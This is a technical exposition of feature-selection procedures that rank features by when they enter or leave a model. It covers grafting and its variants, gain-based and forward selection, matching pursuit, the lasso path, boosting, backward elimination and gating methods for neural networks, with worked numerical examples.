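Grafting refits the model after adding each feature, which is slow when thousands of features are worth adding. In *Incremental Feature Selection and l1 Regularization for Relaxed Maximum-Entropy Modeling* (2004), Riezler and Vasserman proposed *n-best grafting*, which adds the n features with the largest gradients at each step and refits once for the whole batch.

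With n = 100, admitting a thousand features takes ten refits instead of a thousand, but the ranking becomes coarser because all the features in a batch enter at once and are, strictly speaking, tied. An analyst can still sort them by gradient, but these gradients were computed before any feature in the batch was in the model, so they don't reflect the overlap between those features. This is why a first batch of two in the three-feature example takes x₂ along with x₁ and leaves x₃ for later.

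The effect is strongest at the top of the list, where readers look first. The first gradients order standardised features as a correlation filter would, so with n = 100 the top hundred places go to the features that filter would choose, including redundant ones. The ranking reflects the true order of entry only between batches.

### One descent step in place of a refit

Another way to save time is to shorten the refit. *Grafting-Light* (Zhu, Lao and Xing, 2010) proposed alternating between a single descent step on the active weights and admitting up to M new features that pass the gradient test. The paper worked with *conditional random fields*, models that label all the words of a sentence jointly. A full refit of these models may need many gradients, each requiring a pass through all the training sentences.

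The descent step must handle the corners of the l1 penalty, which occur where a weight is zero. The penalty is linear within any region where no weight changes sign, so the program picks the region the descent direction points into, estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients, and takes a step. It sets any weight that would cross zero to exactly zero, then tries shorter steps until the objective falls by enough.

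Zhu and colleagues show that the method converges to the global optimum when the loss is convex, but before converging it adds features that grafting would never add. We can return to the three-feature example, with λ = 0.1, one new feature per round, and steps that move each active weight halfway to its best value.

| Round | w₁ | w₃ | Gradient of x₂ | Gradient of x₃ | Feature admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
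| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | x₁ |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.495 | 0.6 | x₃ |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.25 | 0.29 | active | x₂ |

Under grafting, the gradient of x₂ drops to 0.09 as soon as x₁ is in the model, so x₂ never enters. Here w₁ is still growing when the program tests x₂, so x₁ doesn't yet explain all that it eventually will, and x₂ passes and enters the model. Further steps return the weight of x₂ to zero, and the final model is the same as before, but the entry order includes a feature that the final model doesn't use. If the first step had moved w₁ to less than a third, x₂ would have entered ahead of x₃. The ranking thus depends on the step length, which has nothing to do with the data. Deleting the features whose final weight is zero removes the redundant entries but doesn't correct the order of the rest.

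Zhu and colleagues saw this behaviour in experiments on two tasks. The first used 5,000 short generated sequences, 3,000 of them for training, with 1,000 input features, of which 100 were relevant. The second was noun-phrase chunking, in which a model marks each word of a sentence as starting, continuing or lying outside a noun phrase, with more than three million candidate features. They compared grafting-light with grafting, with an older method that optimises one group of features at a time, and with a batch method that trains all the weights from the start. They varied M, the number of features admitted per step, from 1 to 110.

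In both experiments, grafting-light included more features than grafting during training, but the l1 penalty removed the extra ones, and grafting-light finished with almost as many nonzero weights as the batch method. It was much faster than grafting, especially for small M, and changing M affected it less. With the l1 penalty, the model for the chunking task could drop about 99.9% of its features and lose less than one percentage point of F-score, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that it finds. Grafting and grafting-light also performed about equally well in a later test on Dutch text.

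But the batch method was the fastest in both experiments, the reverse of the 2003 result. The difference comes from the time needed to compute a gradient. In their estimate, Perkins and colleagues counted the derivative of each weight separately, so leaving out most weights saves most of the time. In a conditional random field, most of the time goes into the pass through the sentences, and one pass serves all the weights. The fastest method is therefore the one that needs the fewest passes, even if it uses three million features. So when all the features are available and the model's structure is fixed, an analyst may have little reason to use an incremental method except to obtain the entry order.

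### Does grafting select too few features?

Zhu and colleagues also report that grafting tends to select fewer features than the batch method and to underfit, fitting even the training data less well than it should. The problem was worst when grafting added few features at each step. They attribute this to grafting's greedy strategy of refitting the model fully before looking for more features.

This explanation is hard to accept. All the methods minimised the same convex objective with the same λ, and the program can compute the gradients exactly for such models. If grafting runs to completion, it reaches an optimum regardless of the order in which it adds features. Discrete features such as words may allow several optima, but they all fit the training data equally well. A run with a worse fit must therefore have stopped before reaching an optimum.

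The most likely cause is the stopping rule. Zhu and colleagues ended training when the average change in the objective over several steps fell below a small threshold. They describe this rule for grafting-light and mention no other for grafting. The objective may be falling slowly while many features still pass the gradient test, so the rule doesn't guarantee that the optimality conditions hold at the end, although they write that it does.

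Suppose λ is 0.1 and a hundred unrelated features remain, each with a gradient of 0.15. With the squared loss of the three-feature example, adding one of them lowers the objective by 0.05²/2 = 0.00125. A program that stops when the improvement falls below 0.002 would stop here if it added one feature at a time, leaving out all hundred. If it added them in one batch, the objective would fall by 0.125 and training would continue. This produces the reported pattern of too few features and a poor fit when M is small.

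Inaccurate refits are a less convincing explanation. If a refit ends too soon, the active weights are generally still too small, so extra features pass the test, as in grafting-light. This would give too many features rather than too few. A program that never readmitted a feature once its weight returned to zero could end up with too few, but it's not obvious why this would do the most harm at small M.

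Other experiments also suggest that differences between the methods depend on when they stop. In *Best-Choice Edge Grafting for Efficient Structure Learning of Markov Random Fields*, Chaabene and Huang (2017) ran several relatives of grafting until no candidate passed the gradient test. All of them, including one that refits fully after each addition, reached similar solutions. The solutions differed in quality when the researchers capped the number of additions.

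Stopping early does little harm to the ranking, because it shortens the list without changing the order of the features already on it. But a reader might assume that a missing feature failed the gradient test, when the program may have stopped before reaching it.

### Features that arrive one at a time

Perkins and Theiler designed online grafting for cases where the full set of features doesn't exist when training begins. Their example was image filters, which an analyst can vary endlessly in scale and frequency, so no program could compute them all. Li and colleagues credit them with the first attempt at selecting features from a stream.

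Perkins and Theiler tested it on the tasks of datasets A, B and D, presenting the features in random order. They used a linear model and a second model that represented each feature's effect as a sum of up to ten bell-shaped curves with fixed centres, which allows curved effects and keeps the objective convex. The second model beat the curved SVM on all three tasks, although the SVM had all the features from the start. The linear model again did poorly on threshold max. The time needed to process a new feature hardly grew as more features arrived. A version without the gradient test, which added every new weight and let the penalty remove it, was too slow to run on the digits.

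Wang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Online Feature Selection with Group Structure Analysis*, object that the solution isn't optimal once the program discards features for good, that repeated testing takes a lot of time, and that choosing a good λ requires the whole set of features, which an online method by definition lacks. The objection about time fits poorly with the timings of Perkins and Theiler, for whom each retest was a single dot product, though they had at most 649 features. The objection about λ is harder to answer, because Perkins and Theiler chose λ by cross-validation on the training sets, where every feature was already available.

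In *Online Feature Selection for Pixel Classification*, Glocer, Eads and Theiler (2005) applied online grafting to edge detection, the task of marking the boundaries between objects in an image. Their features were the outputs of image operations such as smoothing and taking gradients, often several in a row. They trained on about 200,000 pixels from four images and tested on 46 other images. Memory could not hold all 2,000 candidate features, so grafting went through them in 40 batches of 50 and lost the ones it discarded. Grafting outperformed both a method that eliminates features one by one and a random search, each of which also examined 2,000 candidates.

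With such batches, whether a feature is selected can depend on when it arrives. In an earlier example, a feature's gradient rose from 0.05 to 0.40 once x₁ was in the model. If that feature arrives in the first batch and x₁ in the second, the program may delete the feature before its gradient is large enough to pass the test. Unlimited memory and complete retesting would protect the final model but not the order in which features enter it, as the earlier run in which x₂ arrived first showed. An analyst would need to repeat the run with the features in shuffled order and see which stay near the top before interpreting an online ranking.

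Glocer and colleagues also fitted a linear model to a known procedure. They replaced the human markings with the output of the Canny edge detector, a standard program that smooths the image, takes its gradient, thins the resulting lines and applies a threshold. A single feature that applied these four operations in order would have matched the detector exactly, but the chance of generating that feature was minuscule. Their program instead found 17 features whose weighted sum approximated the detector well. The list of 17 would still mislead as an explanation of the detector, which applies four operations in sequence rather than adding up 17 parts. A selection method can only rank the candidates it receives, and a close fit doesn't show that the right ones were among them.

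### Choosing the links of a network

Grafting can also select connections between variables. In a *Markov random field* (or Markov network), edges join variables that depend directly on each other. Learning the network means choosing the edges, and incremental methods have a clear advantage at this. Zhu and colleagues modelled images of handwritten letters with one variable for each of 400 pixels, which gives 79,800 possible edges. The batch method had to start with all of them. Its gradients were slow to compute and inaccurate because the network was so dense, and the average letters it learned were blurred. Grafting and grafting-light kept their networks sparse throughout and fitted the images better, and grafting-light was the faster of the two.

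An edge usually has several weights, one for each combination of values that its two variables can take. Basic grafting ranks these weights separately, so if each variable has five values, the edge's 25 weights may be scattered through the list. *Edge grafting* adds all the weights of an edge together. It tests an edge by comparing how often each combination occurs in the data with how often the current model predicts it. The edge's score is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, with that root then divided by the number of combinations. The edge may enter if its score exceeds λ. For example, suppose two yes/no variables are both yes in 40% of cases, both no in 40%, and differ in each of the two possible ways in 10%, while the model predicts 25% for every combination. Each difference is then 0.15 in size, and the score is 0.3/4 = 0.075.

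This makes the ranking easier to read, because each relationship has only one place in it. But the program must count every combination for every pair of variables before it can add the first edge, and then search all the pairs again for each further edge. Lao and Zhu (2014) likewise note in *Contrastive Feature Induction for Efficient Structure Learning of Conditional Random Fields* that evaluating candidates can take up most of the training time in incremental methods.

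Chaabene and Huang save time by testing only some of the edges before each addition. Their program keeps a limited number of edges that have passed the test, replaces the weakest as it finds better ones, and then adds one or more of the best to the network. Edges added at the same time cannot share a variable. On artificial networks of 600 variables, the exhaustive search took nearly ten times as long to add the same number of edges, but the faster settings added more false edges.

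The top of the resulting list is no longer the top of the full list. If a program draws k edges at random and keeps the best, that edge ranks on average about 1/(k + 1) of the way down the full list. With 400 variables and 400 draws, that is about 199th of the 79,800 possible edges. The actual method should do better because it keeps improving its set of candidates, but two runs may still begin with different edges.

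The program also tests edges sooner if they touch a variable that already has many connections. Chaabene and Huang justify this by the hypothesis that real networks have a few highly connected hubs, and they found that it helped recover the true edges. However, they tested this on artificial networks generated to have hubs. In a network without hubs, a variable that gained a few edges early by luck would have its other edges tested sooner, so it could look more central than it is in a list cut off at a fixed length.

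## Other procedures that rank features by order of entry or removal

Grafting is one of many methods that produce a ranking by changing a model one feature at a time. Each method repeatedly scores the candidates, adds or removes one, and adjusts the weights. But the methods differ in how they score candidates and how many weights they adjust, so they can rank the same features differently.

### Estimating the gain from a candidate

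Lee, Ganapathi and Koller compared grafting with an older rule that uses a candidate's *gain* instead of the slope of the loss. In *Inducing Features of Random Fields*, Della Pietra, Della Pietra and Lafferty (1995) define gain as the largest improvement the candidate can bring while all the other weights stay fixed. Their algorithm adds the candidate with the largest gain, refits all the weights and repeats.

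Mikheev points out in *Feature Lattices for Maximum Entropy Modelling* that refitting the whole model for every candidate would take far too long, but that holding the other weights fixed doesn't guarantee the best choice, because a new feature can change all the weights. Della Pietra and colleagues accept this limitation because the approximation lets a program compare thousands of candidates.

They tested the algorithm on English spelling, with a model that assigns a probability to every string of characters. The first feature to enter was a lowercase letter, and its weight made a string with a lowercase letter in a given position about seven times as probable as the same string without one there. The second was a pair of adjacent lowercase letters, and the first thousand included the word endings "ing" and "ly". This entry order is easy to read, but it partly reflects how the algorithm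 builds its candidates. Each candidate is either a property of a single character or an existing feature extended by one such property, so "ing" can't enter until the model contains part of it.

For a yes/no feature, both the slope and the gain have simple formulas. Let p be the share of training cases that have the feature and q the probability that the current model gives it. At a weight of zero, the slope has size |p − q|, and the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is q(1 − q). The gain is

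p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Two features can have the same slope and very different gains.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training cases, p | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Probability under the model, q | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Slope | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Curvature | 0.0475 | 0.25 |
| Slope² / (2 × curvature) | 0.105 | 0.020 |
| Gain | 0.070 | 0.020 |

A's gain is 3.5 times B's because A's slope shrinks more slowly as the weight grows. If B occurred in 62% of the cases, its slope would be 0.12 and a rule based on the slope would choose B, although its gain would still be less than half of A's.

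In the paper that proposed n-best grafting, Riezler and Vasserman describe grafting as estimating the gain with one iteration of Newton's method, starting from a weight of zero. Newton's method replaces the loss curve with a parabola that has the same slope and curvature at that weight, and moves to the parabola's lowest point. The estimated gain is the slope squared divided by twice the curvature. In the example, the estimate for A is too high, but the estimates rank the two features correctly.

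Grafting takes only the first half of this step, because it ranks candidates by slope and never divides by the curvature. The two rules agree when all the candidates have the same curvature, as they do with squared loss and standardised features, where the gain is half the square of the gradient. Standardising also helps with A and B, whose slopes become 0.28 and 0.20. In a logistic classifier, however, the curvature comes to depend on how close the predicted probabilities are to 0 or 1 in the cases where the feature varies, so the two orders can diverge as the model grows. Riezler and Vasserman considered the two rules comparable in speed and accuracy.

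A program can save more time by computing every gain once and never updating the list. Berger and Printz, in *A Comparison of Criteria for Maximum Entropy / Minimum Divergence Feature Selection*, did this with about 1.5 million candidates for a language model. They measured each gain against a base model that predicts a word from the two words before it. The 10,000 features with the highest gains gave a perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses among) of 22.8. The 10,000 with the highest mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, gave 24.2, and the 10,000 most frequent gave 25.9.

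When features are ranked in one pass, several may repeat the same information. Berger and Printz checked for this by comparing the sum of the individual gains with the gain of the whole set. Their *link* features raise the probability of a word when a particular earlier word has a grammatical link to it, while their *trigger* features need only the earlier word to appear somewhere in the sentence. The combined gain of the top 10,000 features was 82% of the sum of their individual gains for links, but only 28% for triggers. Berger and Printz conclude that step-by-step selection is unnecessary for link features. For triggers, a high rank in the one-pass list is weak evidence of how much a feature adds to the others.

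### Forward selection and matching pursuit

*Forward selection* fully refits the model for each candidate feature instead of taking the shortcut of holding the other weights fixed. *On best subset regression* (2011) defines the method as starting with the feature that leaves the smallest squared error on its own, then adding the feature that leaves the smallest squared error in combination with the first, and so on.

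*Orthogonal matching pursuit*, a method from signal processing, refits the model only after choosing a feature. In the version described in *Sequential Attention for Feature Selection* (2022), the method fits the active features by least squares, then adds the feature whose inner product with the remaining error is largest in absolute value. For squared loss and features on a common scale, this product is proportional to the gradient, so the method chooses features as grafting would without a penalty. It stops at a preset number of features. Hsu, Chang and Chen (2018), in *Greedy Active Learning Algorithm for Logistic Regression Models*, also note that grafting is similar to matching pursuit.

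To see how the two methods can disagree, suppose that a measure of illness depends mainly on how far a patient's pulse is above its resting level:

y = 2 × pulse − resting pulse + 0.3 × age + noise.

All three features have mean 0 and variance 1. Pulse and resting pulse have a correlation of 0.9, and age is independent of both. The covariances with y are 1.1 for pulse, 0.8 for resting pulse and 0.3 for age, so both methods start with pulse and give it a weight of 1.1.

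The covariance of resting pulse with the remaining error is now 0.8 − 0.9 × 1.1 = −0.19, while that of age is still 0.3. Orthogonal matching pursuit, the gain rule and grafting with λ = 0.05 therefore all add age. Forward selection adds resting pulse, because a full refit would then raise the weight of pulse to 2 and give resting pulse a weight of −1, which lowers the loss (half the average squared error) by 0.095. Adding age lowers it by only 0.045. The gain rule doesn't choose resting pulse because, with the weight of pulse fixed at 1.1, adding it could lower the loss by only 0.018.

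The two methods disagree because features overlap. Let v be the share of a candidate's variance that the active features cannot predict, which is 0.19 for resting pulse and 1 for age. If the candidate's gradient is g, adding it and refitting everything lowers the loss by g²/(2v). Forward selection therefore ranks candidates by |g|/√v, while orthogonal matching pursuit ranks them by |g|. *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Orthogonal Least Squares* (2016) likewise finds that the rules differ only by a normalisation factor. If no two features overlap, v is always 1, and *Sampling Requirements and Accelerated Schemes for Sparse Linear Regression with Orthogonal Least-Squares* (2016) notes that the methods perform identically in this case.

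*Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares* (2011) lists orthogonal least squares as one of several other names for forward selection. According to the paper, orthogonal matching pursuit solves one system of linear equations per step, while forward selection solves one for every unused feature. *Submodular meets Spectral* (2011) proves that both methods choose subsets within certain bounds of the best possible one. The proof for matching pursuit relies on a lower limit for v, so its guarantee is weaker when features are nearly copies of one another.

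The name "forward selection" can also mislead, because *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) uses it for a method that never changes a weight after setting it. In the example, one pass of that method would give weights of 1.1 for pulse, 0.3 for age and −0.19 for resting pulse, while the true weights are 2, 0.3 and −1.

Riezler and Vasserman tested how much the penalty matters when the gradient chooses the features. They trained a model to pick the correct grammatical analysis of a sentence, adding 100 features at a time. The model reached an F-score of 78.8 with no penalty in the refits and 79.3 with an l1 penalty, using less than a fifth of the features in both cases. Averaging over all the analyses would have scored 68.0, and always picking the best one would have scored 83.6. The 0.5-point difference between the two models is small for a test set of 350 sentences, so most of the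 benefit seems to have come from the selection.

### The lasso path

Grafting works at a single value of λ. An analyst can instead start with λ so large that the penalty keeps every weight at zero, then gradually lower λ to zero. The resulting series of models is called the *lasso path*, and the analyst ranks each feature by the value of λ at which its weight first becomes nonzero.

*Least Angle Regression* (Efron, Hastie and colleagues, 2004) gives a fast way to compute the lasso path. Least-angle regression starts with the feature most correlated with the target and increases its weight until a second feature is equally correlated with the remaining error. It then changes both weights so that the two correlations stay equal as they fall, until a third feature's correlation matches theirs, and so on. The procedure takes about as much computation as one least-squares fit with all the features.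 To get the lasso path, the program must also drop any feature whose weight returns to zero.

In the pulse example, pulse enters at λ = 1.1, age at 0.3 and resting pulse at 0.1, the same order as in grafting. But the two orders can differ. Replace resting pulse with blood pressure, which has a correlation of 0.5 with pulse, and let the covariances with y be 1.0 for pulse, 0.7 for blood pressure and 0.3 for age. While pulse is the only active feature, its weight is 1 − λ, so the gradient of blood pressure has size

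0.7 − 0.5(1 − λ) = 0.2 + 0.5λ.

The gradient of blood pressure equals λ at 0.4, so blood pressure enters the path before age, which enters at 0.3. Grafting with λ = 0.05 immediately gives pulse a weight of 0.95, which reduces the gradient of blood pressure to 0.225, so age enters before blood pressure. Both methods produce the same model at λ = 0.05, but they rank its features differently. Early in the path, the strong penalty keeps the weight of pulse small, so the gradient of blood pressure still reflects information the two features share.

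The lasso path has an advantage as a ranking because it depends on λ and the data, not on the route a program takes to compute it. Efron and colleagues show that a program can also compute the path in reverse, starting from the full least-squares fit. The run in which features arrived in a different order showed that grafting's entry order can depend on the route.

Efron and colleagues applied the method to data on 442 diabetes patients, using ten features to predict how far the disease had progressed a year later. Body mass index entered first, followed by one of six blood serum measurements, blood pressure and another serum measurement. Age entered last. They remark that if a model with the first four features predicts well enough, statisticians could report those four as the important ones. But the fourth feature dropped out after all ten had entered, and came back one step later. A rank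 based on first entry does not show such changes, which are more common in larger problems. With 64 features, including squares and products of the original ten, the lasso took 103 steps, compared with 64 for least-angle regression.

Efron and colleagues also compared the methods on 100 simulated versions of the 64-feature problem. Least-angle regression peaked after ten steps, when its models explained on average 96.3% of the true signal. Forward selection peaked at 95.0% after only three steps and then declined more sharply, which they take as a sign that it is dangerously greedy. However, they took the simulation's true weights from a ten-step run of least-angle regression on the real data, which probably favoured their method. Forward selection also came close with far fewer features, which may matter more to someone who wants a short explanation.

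### Boosting with one feature at a time

*Boosting* builds a model as a sum of many simple models, each chosen to correct the errors of the sum so far. If each simple model uses a single feature, the order in which features first appear is a ranking. Duchi and Singer (2009) note in *Boosting with Structural Sparsity* that many boosting algorithms work as greedy forward selection in which each weight stays fixed once it is chosen. Boosting therefore needs no refits, but it may have to choose the same feature many times before that feature's total weight is right.

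Duchi and Singer add an l1 penalty to this procedure. An unused feature then keeps a weight of zero unless it passes the gradient test. The penalty can also return the weights of earlier features to zero, which ordinary boosting doesn't do.

The size of each correction affects the ranking. Forward stagewise regression, a close relative of boosting, repeatedly makes a tiny change to the weight of the feature most correlated with the remaining error. On the diabetes data, Efron and colleagues used 6,000 such steps and got nearly the same path as the lasso. *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso* (Hastie, Taylor and Tibshirani, 2007) shows that the procedure solves a version of the lasso in which, roughly, weights can't reverse direction. With full-sized steps, the procedure behaves like matching pursuit without refits. In the blood-pressure example, tiny steps would bring in blood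 pressure second, whereas full steps would bring in age second.

The simple models can also be small decision trees, which may combine several features. *Gradient Boosted Feature Selection* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2014) penalises a tree for each feature that no earlier tree has used, but not for reusing features. This resembles the fixed penalty that Perkins and colleagues added to grafting. In a small artificial problem whose classes no straight boundary could separate, an l1-penalised linear model kept only one of the two features it needed and misclassified 54% of the test cases. The boosted trees selected both features and made no errors. But the penalty also favours features already in use, so a slightly better substitute may never enter.

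### Starting with every feature and removing some

Backward procedures start with all the features and remove the least useful, so the last one left ranks first. The best-known is *recursive feature elimination*. *Feature Selection with Annealing for Regression, Classification and Ranking* (Barbu, She and colleagues, 2013) describes it as training a support vector machine, removing a percentage of the features with the smallest weights, and training again. Mikheev used a similar approach with a different kind of model, removing features whose weights had almost no effect. Starting each refit from the previous weights cut the number of training rounds about tenfold.

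Removing several features at once can change the result. Suppose two features are copies of each other, with weights of 0.75 each, and a third has a weight of 1.0. Removing two features at a time drops both copies. If only one copy is removed and the model is refitted, the remaining copy gets a weight of 1.5, and the third feature is removed next.

Barbu and colleagues prune without waiting for training to finish. Their program takes one gradient step on the remaining weights, drops the smallest according to a schedule, and repeats. This is much faster than full retraining and needs the equivalent of only two to ten passes through the data. But all the weights start at zero, so after the first step they are proportional to the gradients, and the first cut removes the same features a correlation filter would. Under one of their schedules, when the goal is to keep ten of 10,000 features, that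 cut leaves only about 1,700.

They tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 cases and 1,000 features, in which neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9 and ten spaced-out features determined the class. Gradual pruning found exactly the right ten in all 100 runs. Boosting with one feature at a time did so in 44% of runs and an l1 penalty in 2%, although every method was given the number of features to select. With 300 cases, pruning succeeded in 31% of runs and the other two in none. The ten relevant features had equal weights and all features had the same scale, conditions that suit a rule that compares weights. The test also did not assess the order in which the method ranked the ten.

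Even with plenty of data, forward and backward rankings can be nearly opposite. Suppose the length of a hospital stay is the sum of the severities of two unrelated injuries, and a nurse's overall rating has a correlation of 0.6 with each severity. If all three features have a variance of 1, the rating has a covariance of 1.2 with the length of stay, and each severity has a covariance of 1.0. Every forward method described here therefore puts the rating first. But a model with all three features gives each severity a weight of 1 and the rating a weight of 0, so a backward method removes the rating first and ranks it last. The rating is the best choice for a hospital that can record only one of the three features, but it is unnecessary if the hospital already records both severities.

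The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a model is fit with squared loss and no penalty, and a feature has weight w after a full refit. Let v be the share of that feature's variance that the model's other features cannot predict. The feature's gradient had size |w|v just before it entered, and adding or removing the feature changes the loss by w²v/2. Orthogonal matching pursuit therefore ranks features by |w|v, forward selection in effect by |w|√v, and recursive elimination by |w|. Features that overlap with others have a small v, so gradients rank them too low for their effect on the loss and weights rank them too high.

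In the pulse example, resting pulse has w = −1 and v = 0.19, so matching pursuit ranks it below age, while forward selection and recursive elimination rank it above. If resting pulse had a weight of −0.4, recursive elimination would still remove age first, because age's weight is smaller in absolute value (0.3 versus 0.4). But removing age would raise the loss by 0.045, compared with only 0.015 for resting pulse.

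| Procedure | Score | Weights refitted | What a high rank means | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grafting | Size of the loss gradient | All active weights, after each addition | The loss fell steeply at entry | One gradient per unused feature and one refit per addition |
| Gain-based selection | Fall in loss with other weights fixed | All active weights, after each addition | Large estimated gain at entry | One single-weight fit per unused feature and one refit per addition |
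| Forward selection | Fall in loss after a full refit | All active weights, for every candidate | Large actual gain at entry | One refit per unused feature at each addition |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | Product with the remaining error | All active weights, after each addition | Closely related to what earlier features left unexplained | One product per unused feature and one refit per addition |
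| Lasso path | Correlation with the remaining error as λ falls | All active weights, continuously | Entered under a strong penalty | About one full least-squares fit, plus steps for features that leave |
| Boosting with single features | Correction to the current errors | Only the chosen weight | Chosen early | One score per feature per round, often over many rounds |
| Recursive elimination | Size of the weight after training | All remaining weights, after each removal | Survived until late | One full training run per round, starting with all features |
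| Gradual pruning | Size of the weight during training | All remaining weights, by one gradient step | Survived until late | Two to ten passes through the data in total |

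## Ranking the inputs of neural networks during training

In a linear model, each feature has a single weight, and the model ignores the feature if that weight is zero. In a neural network, each feature has a separate weight for every unit in the first hidden layer, so setting one of them to zero removes the feature from only that unit's input. The sizes of these weights are also a poor measure of importance. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we double all the weights going into such a unit, along with its constant, and halve all the weights coming out, the network computes the same function, but the features look twice as important when judged by that unit's incoming weights.

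The neural network version of grafting ranks connections, so one feature can enter the model several times. Later methods rank whole features, either by penalising all of a feature's weights together or by multiplying the feature by a learned number. All these methods minimise a loss that isn't convex, so training from different starting weights can end in different local minima, which may use different features.

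### Penalising a feature's weights as a group

Let Wⱼₖ be the weight from feature j to hidden unit k, with K units in the first layer. The *group lasso* minimises

loss + λ Σⱼ √(Wⱼ₁² + … + Wⱼ_K²).

The square root has a corner only where all K weights are zero, so the penalty sets either all of a feature's weights to zero or none of them. Suppose a feature feeds two units and the loss for each weight w is (w − a)²/2, where a, the weight's value without a penalty, is 0.3 for one and 0.4 for the other. With λ = 0.35, separate l1 penalties would reduce the weights to 0 and 0.05, so the feature would lose one connection but stay in the model. The group penalty shrinks both weights by the same factor, to 0.09 and 0.12, and sets both to zero once λ reaches 0.5, the length of the vector (0.3, 0.4).

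Ordinary gradient descent doesn't bring weights to exactly zero under an l1 penalty. The penalty's slope stays at λ however small the weight is, so the weight jumps over zero. With λ = 0.5 and a step length of 0.1, each step moves a useless weight by 0.05, so a weight that starts at 0.03 alternates between 0.03 and −0.02. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) notes that networks with an l1 penalty on their input weights therefore need a cut-off after training.

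Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, avoid this by following each gradient step with a second step that can set weights to exactly zero. They also add a direct linear connection from each feature to the output:

f(x) = Σⱼ θⱼxⱼ + g(x),

where g is an ordinary network. Training minimises the loss plus λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|, subject to

|Wⱼₖ| ≤ M|θⱼ| for every feature j and unit k.

If θⱼ is zero, all the first-layer weights of feature j must be zero. With M = 10, the default, a feature with θⱼ = 0.02 can have first-layer weights of up to 0.2. With M = 0, only the linear part remains and the method is the ordinary lasso.

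It might seem that a feature with a purely curved effect could never enter, since it has no use for a linear weight. The calculation behind grafting's gradient test shows otherwise. Let g₀ be the gradient for θⱼ and gₖ the gradient for Wⱼₖ, with feature j out of the model. Moving θⱼ to a small value of size ε allows each first-layer weight to move by up to Mε. The loss can then fall by about ε(|g₀| + M Σₖ|gₖ|), while the penalty rises by λε. The feature can enter if

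|g₀| + M Σₖ|gₖ| > λ.

With M = 10 and 50 hidden units, first-layer gradients of only 0.001 each together add 0.5 to the left-hand side, even if g₀ is zero.

LassoNet ranks features by the order in which it removes them. It first trains the full network without a penalty, then raises the penalty strength λ in small steps, continuing each time from the previous weights, until no features remain. The last feature removed ranks first. Lemhadri and colleagues report that the whole sequence takes about as long as training a single model. The ranking requires no further training, but they train a new network on a chosen subset to get the best predictions from it, because the penalty has shrunk the weights.

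Programs for the ordinary lasso usually go the other way, from few features to many. Lemhadri and colleagues tried both directions on house prices in Boston, after adding 13 columns of random noise to the 13 real features. They found that starting from a small set led to local minima with higher test errors. The test error was lowest with 13 features in the model, 12 of them real.

LassoNet sometimes selects irrelevant features. *Provable Identifiability of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks via LASSO Regularization* (2023) compared LassoNet with a two-layer network trained under a lasso penalty, using simulations with 500 training cases and 100 features, ten of them relevant. With little noise, LassoNet had slightly lower test error but selected far more irrelevant features. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020) also concludes from simulations that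 standard lasso-type penalties may not be aggressive enough for highly nonlinear models.

### Gates that multiply each feature

A *gate* is a learned number that multiplies a feature before it reaches the network. If an l1 penalty applied only to the gates, training could lower the penalty without changing the network's predictions. For example, cutting a gate from 1 to 0.01 and multiplying the feature's first-layer weights by 100 would reduce that gate's penalty to 1% of its original value.

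One remedy is to put an l2 penalty on both the gate and the weights. Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, prove that this is equivalent to the group lasso. Let γ be a feature's gate and ω the vector of its K raw weights, so that the weights the network actually applies are γω. For any numbers,

½(γ² + ‖ω‖²) ≥ |γ|·‖ω‖,

where ‖ω‖ is the length of the vector, and the two sides are equal when |γ| = ‖ω‖. For applied weights of length 0.09, an even split of 0.3 × 0.3 costs 0.09λ, while 0.1 × 0.9 costs 0.41λ. Since training minimises the total, it ends at the even split, where the cost is λ times the length of the applied weights. This is the group penalty, but in a smooth form that ordinary gradient descent can handle.

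With two gates per feature, the penalty becomes λ times the length to the power 2/3, and with three gates the power is 1/2. These penalties shrink large weights less and come closer to counting features. On the six datasets that Lemhadri and colleagues had used, Kolb and colleagues found that one gate per feature often did worse than LassoNet, but two or three gates did better for almost every number of features. The features are again ranked by training at a series of λ values and noting when each one drops out.

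*Stochastic gates* instead penalise the probability that a gate is open. At each training step, the program draws

zⱼ = max(0, min(1, μⱼ + εⱼ)),

where μⱼ is learned and εⱼ is normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It multiplies feature j by zⱼ and minimises

average loss over the draws + λ Σⱼ Φ(μⱼ/σ),

where Φ(μⱼ/σ) is the probability that zⱼ is above zero. Training starts with μⱼ = 0.5, so if σ is 0.5, every gate is open in 84% of draws. The slope of the penalty almost vanishes once μⱼ is well above zero, so features that stay in the model lose little of their weight.

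The noise also lets rejected features return. A gate with μⱼ = −0.5 still opens in 16% of draws, and each opening provides a test of whether the feature lowers the loss. Grafting similarly retests unused features. In one run reported in *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates*, the gate of a relevant feature closed early and reopened after about 4,000 passes through the data, but it stayed closed when the noise was removed.

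After training, the program drops the noise and sets each gate to μⱼ, limited to the range from 0 to 1. The gate values rank the inputs from a single run, but on artificial data all the gates ended at 0 or 1, which left the inputs in two tied groups. A finer ranking requires retraining at several values of λ.

An older family of gates uses the *Concrete* distribution, also known as Gumbel-softmax, which approximates a yes/no draw by a smooth function:

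zⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−(aⱼ + εⱼ)/τ)).

Here aⱼ is learned, εⱼ is noise from a logistic distribution, and τ is a temperature. As τ falls, zⱼ gets closer to 0 or 1 but never reaches either. The values of aⱼ therefore rank the features without discarding any, and an analyst who wants a smaller model must choose a cut-off and retrain. A variant called *hard concrete* stretches the range of zⱼ slightly and clips it, so zⱼ can be exactly 0.

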